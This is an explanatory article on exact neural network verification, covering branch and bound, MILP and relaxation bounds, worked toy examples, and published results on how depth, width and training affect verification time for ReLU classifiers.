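# How depth, width and layer types affect the time needed to verify a neural network exactly

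## What exact verification does and where its time goes

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, and attack algorithms, which search for slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies, can miss such inputs even where they exist. Given enough time, an exact verifier (often called a "complete verifier") either proves that a property holds over the whole region or finds an input that violates it. The problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. How close a network comes to that worst case depends heavily on its depth, its width and the types of layer it contains.

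### Networks, properties and phases

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a value x, and passes on max(x, 0). This activation function, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, has two linear phases. The neuron is off when x is negative, and passes on 0. Otherwise it is on, and passes on x unchanged. The output layer usually has no ReLU. Depth is the number of hidden layers, though some authors also count the output layer. Width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

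Most verification experiments concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image it labels correctly if the correct label keeps the highest score for every input whose coordinates each differ from the image's by at most a perturbation radius ε. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) encode such a property as extra layers, so that the network outputs a single number, the margin. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin over the allowed inputs is positive.

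An incomplete verifier computes a safe lower bound on that smallest margin. If the bound is positive, it is a proof, but a negative bound leaves the question open. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared the two kinds of verifier on small classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that the largest radius any incomplete verifier could certify was less than half the true one. They also point out that an exact verifier with a time limit leaves some questions open, as an incomplete one does, but that a longer limit will settle more of them.

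The phases make the minimum hard to find. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is a linear function of its input, and linear programming (LP), the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints, can find the minimum. Verifiers therefore start by computing pre-activation bounds for each neuron, which are numbers l and u such that l ≤ x ≤ u over the whole input region. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off, and if l ≥ 0, it is always on. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so its bounds don't determine its phase.

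### Searching over the phases

Some early exact verifiers were based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that pairs a solver for true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes one such tool, Planet, in which a satisfiability solver assigns phases to neurons one after another. Before each new choice, an LP checks whether any input could still be compatible with the phases assigned so far. If none could, the solver stores the conflicting combination as a new constraint so that it never tries it again. Reluplex, another SMT verifier from 2017, repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time and splits a neuron into its two phases only after repairing that neuron's constraint too many times.

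Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the same choices to a general-purpose optimizer. For one unstable ReLU with input x, output y and bounds l and u, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and write:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0, which is the off phase. Setting a = 1 turns the last constraint into y ≤ x, so y = x, which is the on phase. This is called a big-M encoding, after the large constants (here u and −l) that switch a constraint off when it should not apply. The size of these constants can greatly affect verification time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing bounds before the main search.

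Branch and bound is the general scheme behind all of this. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it, and MILP solvers run a search of the same kind internally. The loop goes as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If it is positive, stop with a proof. Otherwise, put the problem on a list.
2. Take a problem off the list and split it into two subproblems.
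3. Bound the margin from below in each subproblem, using a relaxation: an easier problem that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones.
4. Evaluate the network on some concrete inputs as well. If one of them has a margin of zero or less, stop with that counterexample.
5. Discard every subproblem with a positive lower bound and put the others on the list.
6. If the list is empty, stop with a proof. If not, go back to step 2.

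A split can act on a neuron, with x ≤ 0 in one subproblem and x ≥ 0 in the other, or on the input, by halving the range of one coordinate. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting very effective on small networks with few inputs, where a narrower region makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer. It scales badly to images because they have many input coordinates. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072, so *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits neurons instead. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with fast bound computations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's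 annual contest used this design, running linear bound computations on graphics processors (GPUs) inside branch and bound.

### Computing the bounds

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough for a reader to compare bounding methods by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons, whose values before the ReLU are p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂. The output is −max(p, 0) − max(q, 0), which has a true minimum of −4, and the task is to prove that it stays above −5. Both p and q range from −4 to 4, so both neurons are unstable.

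Interval arithmetic bounds each layer from the ranges of the neurons in the previous layer, as if these neurons varied independently. Each ReLU here outputs a value between 0 and 4, so the bound on the output is −8, which is too weak for a proof. The method takes very little compute, but it cannot use the relation q = −p, which prevents the two ReLUs from both reaching 4.

Ehlers's triangle relaxation keeps such dependencies. It replaces an unstable ReLU with the triangle bounded below by the lines y = 0 and y = x and above by the line y = u(x − l)/(u − l). This is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU with these bounds, and the MILP encoding gives the same triangle if a can take any value between 0 and 1. In the toy network, the upper lines are (p + 4)/2 and (q + 4)/2. Since p + q = 0, they add up to 4, so the output is at least −4. In larger networks, an LP solver has to find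 this minimum. Bunel and colleagues identify these LPs as a bottleneck and note that the time needed to solve them can rise steeply with network size.

Backward linear bounds can be computed without solving an LP. They keep the triangle's upper line but use only one lower line, y = αx, with α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the method replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds it, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. Evaluating the resulting expression at the worst corner of the input region gives the bound (again −4 in the toy network). CROWN is the best-known version. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that tuning α by gradient descent can give tighter bounds than an LP, because the tuning also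 tightens the bounds of the hidden neurons, which the LP keeps fixed.

### How many cases there are, and how many a solver visits

With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k combinations of phases, and each combination is a linear problem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the worst-case time as 2^k times the time for one bound computation. Having ten fewer unstable neurons cuts this worst-case time by a factor of 1,024.

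Many combinations contain no inputs, or almost none, and an exact verifier must detect them. In the toy network, p and q can share a phase only on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two neurons receive the same x, between −1 and 1, and the network outputs the difference of their ReLUs, which is always 0. If the search assigns "off" to one neuron and "on" to the other, the case is impossible except at x = 0, but backward bounds still return −1 for it, and the search never reaches a proof. An LP check for impossible combinations makes the method exact again.

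Bounding saves more time, because a positive bound on a subproblem settles every combination of phases inside it, however many neurons are still unstable. The following figures from Tjeng and colleagues, for MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, show the size of this saving. The networks differ in both training and architecture, and both affect the times.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Search nodes, mean | Search nodes, median | Mean time |
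|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 200 | 400 | 55 | 87 | 0 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 500 | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 39 | 312 s |
| Small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 0 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 8 | 0 | 46 s |

For the small convolutional network, 2^546 has 165 digits, but the solver never explored more than 50,360 nodes on any image, although the 1,200-second limit cut some searches short. On at least half of the images it explored none, because the initial bounds were enough. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solve time follows the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of labels that the bounds cannot rule out far more closely than the total number of ReLUs. The table supports their conclusion about the total, but it also shows that the number of unstable ReLUs does not reliably predict solve time by itself, since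 the network with 298 took more than twice as long as the one with 546.

### Subproblems times cost

A simple piece of accounting helps here:

total time ≈ number of subproblems × time per subproblem

The initial bounding counts as the first subproblem, and it can take a long time. The large convolutional network in the table needed about a tenth as many search nodes as the two-layer network of 400 neurons but took twelve times as long to verify, presumably because so much of the time went into bounding its 48,064 neurons before the search began.

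Reducing the number of subproblems often increases the time each one takes. On the easier CIFAR-10 properties in Xu and colleagues' comparison, the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues needed 585 branches on average and took 522 seconds. Xu and colleagues' own verifier, which computes backward bounds on a GPU, needed 2,589 branches and took 12 seconds. It solved more than four times as many subproblems, but each took roughly one two-hundredth of the time, partly because a GPU handles hundreds of them at once. Zhou and colleagues' most thorough method of tightening bounds halved the number of subproblems on the nn4sys benchmark, from 4.4 to 2.1 million, but the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

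A change of architecture can affect both the number of subproblems and the time each one takes. It can add unstable neurons, which add cases to check. It can also loosen the bounds, so that the search has to split further before a bound turns positive. Loose bounds also make some neurons look unstable when they never change phase. Finally, more layers or larger ones can make each bound take longer to compute. These effects are hard to separate in practice. Zhou and colleagues mention a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons on which recomputing all bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Existing verifiers therefore tend to compute the bounds of hidden neurons once, at the start, and keep them. This makes each subproblem faster to solve, but any looseness in the initial bounds then remains throughout the search.

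### Reading the reported times

Verifiers run under a timeout and return an inconclusive answer when it expires, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes. In VNN-COMP, each instance consists of a property, a network and a timeout. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores 0. Finishing sooner within the time limit earns no extra points. Research papers more often report the mean time, the share of instances solved, or the share that timed out.

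Mean verification times are easy to misread because times vary greatly between inputs. For the small convolutional network above, the solver explored at most 201 nodes on 90 percent of the images but more than 20,000 on the hardest one percent, so a few images largely determine the mean.

Timeouts make mean solving times even harder to interpret. Suppose a verifier solves nine problems in 10 seconds each and times out on a tenth after an hour. The mean over solved problems is 10 seconds. Counting the tenth as 3,600 seconds raises the mean to 369, which is still too low because the tenth problem would have taken longer than an hour by an unknown amount. A mean over solved problems can therefore improve when the problems get harder, because the hard ones drop out of it. It can also make a stronger verifier look slower. On the oval22 benchmark, Zhou and colleagues list one verifier that proved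 20 properties at a mean of 29 seconds and another that proved 27 at a mean of 46 seconds.

Ladner and colleagues report the share of properties that timed out for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 6.6 percent timed out on a convolutional network called CNN-7 and 14.3 percent on a wider version of it. The networks tested at ε = 8/255 had the same two architectures but were trained separately, and their shares were almost equal, at about 1.3 percent.

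Even this measure depends on the time limit. Many papers therefore print a cactus plot, which shows how many instances a verifier solves as the time limit grows. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) compares five verifiers on 300 robustness problems. Neurify proved far more cases than any other verifier at very short limits, but it never proved more than 150 at any limit.

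## How bounds loosen with each layer, in a small network worked by hand

Bounds tend to get looser from one layer to the next, and a network with two neurons per layer is enough to show how this happens. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. Every layer computes the sum and the difference of the two values it receives, and each result passes through a ReLU before it reaches the next layer:

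- Layer 1: s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and d₁ = x₁ − x₂
- Layer 2: s₂ = a + b and d₂ = a − b, where a = max(s₁, 0) and b = max(d₁, 0)
- Layer 3: s₃ = s₂ + e and d₃ = s₂ − e, where e = max(d₂, 0)

The ReLU after s₂ has no effect, because a and b are never negative. Suppose a verifier has to show that d₃ is never negative either.

### Where the bounds stop being exact

In layer 1, interval arithmetic gives both neurons a range of −2 to 2, which is exact. For example, s₁ reaches 2 at the input (1, 1), and d₁ reaches 2 at (1, −1).

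After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives s₂ a range of 0 to 4. But a and b can't both be 2, because a reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and b only if x₂ = −1. When both are positive, they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise at least one of them is 0, so the sum is again at most 2. The true range of s₂ is therefore 0 to 2, half as wide as the computed one. The computed range of d₂, −2 to 2, is exact, since either ReLU can output 2 while the other outputs 0.

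In layer 3, interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 0 and 2 from a number between 0 and 4, so it puts d₃ between −2 and 4. The true range is 0 to 2. If a ≥ b, then e = a − b and d₃ = 2b. If a < b, then e = 0 and d₃ = a + b. Both expressions always lie between 0 and 2.

A ReLU applied to d₃ would always be on, so the verifier could treat it as linear. But the computed bounds of −2 and 4 make it look unstable. Three neurons in the network really are unstable (s₁, d₁ and d₂), and this falsely unstable one raises the worst-case number of phase combinations from 8 to 16.

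### What the triangle relaxation recovers

The triangle relaxation keeps track of the fact that s₂ and e both depend on a and b. Since d₂ lies between −2 and 2, the upper line for its ReLU is (d₂ + 2)/2, so e ≤ (a − b + 2)/2. Substituting this gives

d₃ = a + b − e ≥ a/2 + 3b/2 − 1 ≥ −1.

This bound is better than −2 but still too weak, and it is the best these triangles allow. At the input (−1, 0), both first-layer ReLUs are off, so a, b and d₂ can all be 0. The true value of e is then 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1. Backward linear bounds use the same upper line, so they cannot do better than −1 either.

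| Neuron | True range | Interval arithmetic | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and d₁ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| s₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| d₂ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| s₃ | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4.5 |
| d₃ | 0 to 2 | −2 to 4 | −1 to 3 |

Splitting on d₂ shows that d₃ is never negative. In the subproblem with d₂ ≥ 0, e = a − b, so d₃ = 2b ≥ 0. In the subproblem with d₂ ≤ 0, e = 0, so d₃ = a + b ≥ 0. The verifier has solved two subproblems to establish the sign of a neuron that never changes sign. The extra layer added this branch, as no split was needed in layer 2, where interval arithmetic was enough to show that s₂ is never negative.

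It also matters which neuron the verifier splits. If it splits both first-layer neurons instead, it gets four subproblems. The triangle relaxation proves three of them if the verifier recomputes the bounds on d₂ after splitting (which matters more in deeper networks). In the fourth, s₁ and d₁ are both on, so d₂ = 2x₂, which still ranges from −2 to 2. The bound on d₃ is still −1, so the verifier has to split d₂ anyway.

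### Adding neurons instead of layers

Now suppose the first layer gains more neurons. Each is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the inputs vary independently over a box. Interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact range of every first-layer neuron, however many there are, so none can be falsely unstable.

Width still loosens the bounds, because each unstable ReLU needs a relaxation. The top of the triangle is furthest from the ReLU at x = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, this is 1. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of distance to define instability for activation functions in general, calling a neuron unstable if its upper and lower linear bounds differ anywhere in its range.

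In a network with one hidden layer, each unstable neuron can loosen the output bound by at most −ul/(u − l) times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. Only neurons with negative outgoing weights loosen the lower bound on the output, because the triangle's lower edges coincide with the ReLU. These errors add up, but one neuron's error does not affect another neuron's bounds.

The sum is also only an upper limit on the error in the relaxed minimum. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, two ReLUs with bounds of −4 and 4 could each contribute an error of 2, and the relaxation is off by 4 at p = q = 0. But the true output there is 0 and its minimum elsewhere is −4, so the relaxed minimum is still correct.

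If the network has a second hidden layer, widening the first layer affects the second layer's bounds too. Each second-layer neuron then sums over more first-layer outputs, which interval arithmetic treats as independent.

### The general rule for interval widths

Take a neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ, whose inputs have intervals of widths δ₁, …, δₙ. Interval arithmetic assumes that every input can be at its worst end at the same time, so the neuron's own interval has width |w₁|δ₁ + … + |wₙ|δₙ. For a whole layer, this becomes

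Δᵢ = |Wᵢ| δᵢ₋₁

where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix, |Wᵢ| contains the absolute values of its entries, and δᵢ₋₁ lists the widths of the previous layer's outputs. The neuron's constant term moves the interval without changing its width. A ReLU then leaves the width alone if it is always on, reduces it to 0 if it is always off, and cuts it from u − l to u if it is unstable. In the worked example, the two widths are 4 and 4 in layer 1, 4 and 4 in layer 2, and 6 and 6 in layer 3. The true widths in layer 3 are 4 and 2.

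If all the inputs to a neuron have equally wide intervals, the weighted sum multiplies that width by the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, so the interval widens only if this sum is above 1. The ReLU can narrow the interval but not widen it. If no neuron's absolute weights add up to more than 1, the widest interval cannot grow with depth, and if every neuron's add up to less than 1, it shrinks at every layer.

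In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues worked out the average case for untrained networks with random weights. In these networks, a ReLU halves the expected width of the bounds, so each layer multiplies that width by (n/2)·E|W|, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. The bounds again widen on average when this factor is above 1. With Xavier initialization, a common way to choose the starting weights, the factor is √n/4, which is 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues proposed smaller starting weights that make the factor exactly 1.

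The factor depends on n, so one wide layer can widen the next layer's intervals as much as several narrow layers would. With Xavier weights, the intervals stay the same width from layer to layer when n is 16 and double in width at every layer when n is 64.

### Wide intervals and loose intervals

An interval can be wide and still exact. For example, a neuron that only multiplies a single input by ten has an exact interval ten times as wide as the input's. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore measure tightness, the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of the interval that interval arithmetic computes. A value of 1 means the interval is exact, and a value near 0 means it is very loose.

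For a network without ReLUs, both widths have formulas. The exact half-widths come from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values, which lets positive and negative terms cancel. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute values before multiplying, so it loses the cancellation. In the worked example with its ReLUs removed, two sum-and-difference layers in a row turn x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the true half-width is 2, but interval arithmetic gives 4. After ten layers, the true half-width is 32 and interval arithmetic gives 1,024.

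Mao and colleagues proved that, at random initialization, tightness falls with both width and depth. With one hidden layer of d neurons, it falls in proportion to 1/√d, and is about 0.056 for 500 neurons. It falls exponentially with the number of layers. For 2,000 neurons in total, their formulas give a tightness of about 0.028 with one hidden layer and at most 0.003 with four hidden layers of 500. This supports the claim that depth loosens bounds more than width, but only for interval arithmetic and untrained networks. The experiments on untrained ReLU networks showed the same two trends.

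Once a network is trained, an extra layer can make its intervals either looser or tighter. When Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks directly on interval bounds, using CIFAR-10 and ε = 2/255, tightness fell rapidly with depth up to 7 layers and then rose up to 13. They attribute the rise to stronger regularization, which made the deeper networks easier to bound but worse at fitting the training data. As they widened a 7-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width, tightness fell gradually.

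The training method can matter far more than depth or width. On one 4-layer convolutional network at ε = 2/255, tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs found by an attack) and 0.803 after training on interval bounds. These figures describe growth from an input region so small that no ReLU changes phase, but on a small MNIST network, figures of this kind differed from exact values by only 2.2 percent at ε = 0.1.

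### The convex relaxation barrier

Most leading verifiers use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, but these can compound too. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list three sources of looseness in methods that relax each ReLU separately:

- The relaxation takes a separate range for each neuron in a layer, and so can lose the correlations between them.
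- The method computes bounds layer by layer and incurs some gap each time. Loose bounds in early layers then loosen the later ones, which the authors expect to be a problem for very deep networks.
- Every unstable ReLU adds some error of its own.

No method of this kind can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation does when every hidden neuron has the best bounds that relaxation can provide. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. To find out how much it matters, they solved a separate LP for each bound on each hidden neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

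The table gives some of their results on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies, either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. The exact verifier had an hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the table shows a range that contains the true robust error.

| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Robust error, exact verifier | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation |
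|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 14.4–30.8% | 60.1% |
| 2 of 100 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% |
| 2 of 100 | Standard | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% |
| 2 of 100 | On relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% |

The relaxation misses the true answer by about as much on the network with one hidden layer as on the network with two, even though the one-layer network's pre-activation bounds are exact and no looseness has carried over from earlier layers. The one-layer network has two and a half times as many neurons, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and width, but it does show that a single wide layer can produce a large gap. As with interval arithmetic, training had a strong effect, and the gap nearly closed when the network had been trained on relaxation bounds.

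### Tighter relaxations of one neuron

The triangle bounds a ReLU's output using only the number that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), bounds the output more tightly by using the previous layer's outputs, which make up that number. In the worked example, e = max(a − b, 0). Since a and b are never negative, e can never exceed a. The tighter relaxation includes this inequality, which gives d₃ = a + b − e ≥ b ≥ 0, so the proof no longer needs a split.

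A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to pick the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. They tested the idea on fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 1,000 test images except those the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method verified and its mean time per image. None of the methods branches, so they are all incomplete verifiers. The last column counts the images on which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any verifier could verify.

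| Network (layers × width) | Backward bounds | Backward bounds, tightened | Triangle LP | Triangle LP, tightened | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 820 |
| 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 901 |
| 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |

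The tightened backward bounds verified more images than the triangle LP on all four networks and took much less time. The effect of depth on the number of images verified is less clear. Both networks of a given width had the same ε. At width 200, the 9-layer network was harder to verify, as it should be if looseness simply compounds with each layer. But at width 100, the two untightened methods verified slightly more images on the 9-layer network, and only the tightened ones verified fewer. This may be because each network was trained separately. Depth had a much clearer effect on the time per image. Three more layers made the triangle LP about 8 times slower at width 100 and 13 times slower at width 200.

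### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound groups of ReLUs jointly. In the worked example, such a relaxation can include the constraint a + b ≤ 2, which no separate bound on a or b implies. This gives the exact upper bound of 2 on s₂, while the triangle relaxation gives 3.

However, even the best possible relaxation of this kind is not exact if it works layer by layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show this with a small network whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). A convex relaxation that includes two points also includes every point between them, so it includes (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from these outputs. The true minimum is 1, but the value at (1, 1) is 0, so the relaxation cannot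 give a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together can still leave an arbitrarily large error. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct a network on which this happens. They insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of jointly relaxed layers spans the two parts of the network that matter. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation fails to capture a dependency. Branching makes the method exact, and in the worst case a multi-neuron relaxation needs no more subproblems than a single-neuron one.

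But these relaxations take a long time to compute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compromise by computing joint bounds only for groups of two or three neurons that look likely to tighten the result. The groups have to be small because the number of joint bounds grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. They added the method to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, and used it only for the initial bounds, since repeating it after every split would take too long.

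Marabou was tested on two MNIST networks, labelled 5 × 100 and 8 × 100, with 100 robustness problems for each network and a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to 0. With ordinary backward bounds, Marabou solved 97 problems on the shallower network but 33 on the deeper one. With partial multi-neuron bounds, it solved 100 on the shallower network and 98 on the deeper one. With joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it solved 40 and 0, because computing the bounds took so long.

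Better initial bounds helped far more on the deeper network, as one would expect if looseness compounds with depth. But that network also has more neurons, so depth may not be the only reason. The extra work isn't always worthwhile. Shmuel and Katz found that ordinary backward bounds were faster on many easy problems.

### How hard narrow networks can be

Depth alone can make verification hard in the worst case, even in narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and no limit on depth, verification takes polynomial time at width 1 but is NP-complete at width 4. The question is still open for widths 2 and 3. Their proof uses networks built to encode logical puzzles in the digits of the input, so it doesn't show how long a verifier will typically take on a trained network.

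## Small digit classifiers varied one parameter at a time

The simplest way to measure how depth affects verification time in trained networks is to start from one base network and change one parameter at a time. Xu, Shriver and colleagues wrote in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020) that Bunel and colleagues were the first they knew of to explicitly vary the parameters of verification problems.

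### PCAMNIST

Bunel and colleagues built a dataset called PCAMNIST to vary one parameter of the problem at a time. Its networks decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. Their inputs are the first few principal components of the image (the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across the dataset), so the experimenter can choose how many inputs a network has. The base network has 10 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 25 neurons and one output. The property to verify is that the score for "odd" exceeds the score for "even" by no more than a set limit. Changing this limit changes the margin by which the property is true or false. In the base problem, the property is true with a margin of 1,000.

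| Parameter varied | Values | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5, 10, 25, 100, 500, 784 | 100 | 87.3–98.8% |
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50–175 | 95.2–96.1% |
| Neurons per layer | 10, 15, 25, 50, 100 | 40–400 | 95.8–96.1% |
| Margin | 12 values from −10,000 to 10,000 | 100 | 96.1% |

The dataset has 27 problems, and each solver had two hours and one processor core per problem. The solvers included Reluplex, Planet and several branch-and-bound verifiers that Bunel and colleagues wrote. They also included MIPplanet, which takes bounds from the triangle relaxation and passes the big-M encoding to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer.

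Wider networks took longer to verify, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the larger number of nonlinearities. More inputs also made the problems harder, as did a margin close to zero, whether the property was true or false. Nearly all the solvers showed similar trends, which suggests that some properties are inherently hard to verify. MIPplanet's times were less consistent, possibly because Gurobi uses different strategies for problems of different sizes.

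Bunel and colleagues also varied depth, but their discussion does not describe a trend. Xu, Shriver and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that performance varied with the number of layers, the number of inputs and the number of neurons per layer.

PCAMNIST can't show whether depth or width adds more to verification time, because changing either one also changes the number of hidden neurons. Going from 2 to 7 layers raises that number from 50 to 175, so any extra verification time may come only from the added neurons. Going from 10 to 100 neurons per layer raises it much more, from 40 to 400.

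Widening the layers may also loosen the bounds more than adding layers does. Under the √n/4 rule for untrained networks with Xavier weights, the interval width changes by a factor of 1.25 from the first hidden layer to the last in the 2-layer network and 3.8 in the 7-layer one. The factor rises from 0.5 at the smallest of the five layer widths to 15.6 at the largest. These figures are only a rough guide, because trained networks behave differently and most of these solvers use tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

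A margin of 1,000 may also be harder to prove for some networks than for others. Bunel and colleagues held the margin fixed, but the scale of a network's outputs can change with its architecture. Multiplying a network's output weights by ten also multiplies the errors in the relaxed output by ten, which makes a margin of 1,000 smaller relative to those errors.

Bunel and colleagues trained one network for each combination of parameters, so their findings on depth come from six networks and those on width from five. They warn readers to be careful about generalizing from such a small dataset.

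### A shallow network and a deeper one

Bunel and colleagues also tested their solvers on two existing benchmarks with few inputs. The CollisionDetection network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has 6 inputs, a layer of 40 neurons followed by max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each group), and a layer of 19 neurons. Most solvers settled every one of its 500 properties within about 10 seconds.

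The second benchmark, ACAS, comes from an aircraft collision avoidance system that recommends horizontal manoeuvres. Its networks have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, and there are 188 properties to verify. Most solvers timed out on the hardest properties. Reluplex solved 149 within two hours. BaBSB, the best of Bunel and colleagues' own verifiers on this benchmark, solved 185 within one hour and matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time.

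The deeper ACAS networks were clearly harder to verify than the CollisionDetection networks, but they also have more hidden neurons (300 against 59), and the two benchmarks test different kinds of property on different tasks.

The ACAS results also show how much the choice of verifier matters on a network of this depth. The table gives the mean time per subproblem for a subset of 20 properties.

| Solver | What it splits | Mean time per subproblem |
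|---|---|---|
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s |
| MIPplanet | ReLUs, through Gurobi | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 0.30 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | 1.69 s |
| BaBSB | Inputs | 1.81 s |
| BaB | Inputs | 2.11 s |

At these rates, Planet could process almost 5 million subproblems in two hours and BaBSB only about 4,000. BaBSB still solved far more properties because it needed far fewer subproblems for each. BaB always halves the input with the widest range, while BaBSB estimates which split would raise the lower bound most. This splitting rule cut the number of subproblems by a factor of about ten, and most of the remaining reduction came from better bounds.

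### Recomputing bounds after a split

After a split, a verifier can keep its existing bounds for the hidden neurons or recompute them for the smaller problem. To compare the two, Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a region centred on the input with the lowest output. At each size, they computed one lower bound with the original triangles and another with triangles rebuilt for that region. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on both benchmarks and helped more on the deeper ACAS network.

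The reason is easy to see in the three-layer network from the previous section. Suppose the verifier has narrowed x₁ to between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ to between −0.25 and 0.25. Both first-layer ReLUs are now always on, so a + b = 2x₁ and d₂ = 2x₂, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The rebuilt triangle for d₂ gives e ≤ x₂ + 0.25, and therefore

d₃ = 2x₁ − e ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.25 ≥ 0.5.

This is the true minimum. The original triangle is still based on d₂ ranging from −2 to 2, so it gives only e ≤ x₂ + 1, and the bound on d₃ falls to −0.25. The verifier would then need another split to prove something it could have proved without one. In a deeper network, every further layer has its own outdated triangles, and their errors add to those from earlier layers.

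Recomputing all bounds after each split made a large difference to the results on ACAS. The verifiers reluBaB and Planet use the same relaxation and both split ReLUs, but only reluBaB recomputes all its bounds, and it clearly outperformed Planet.

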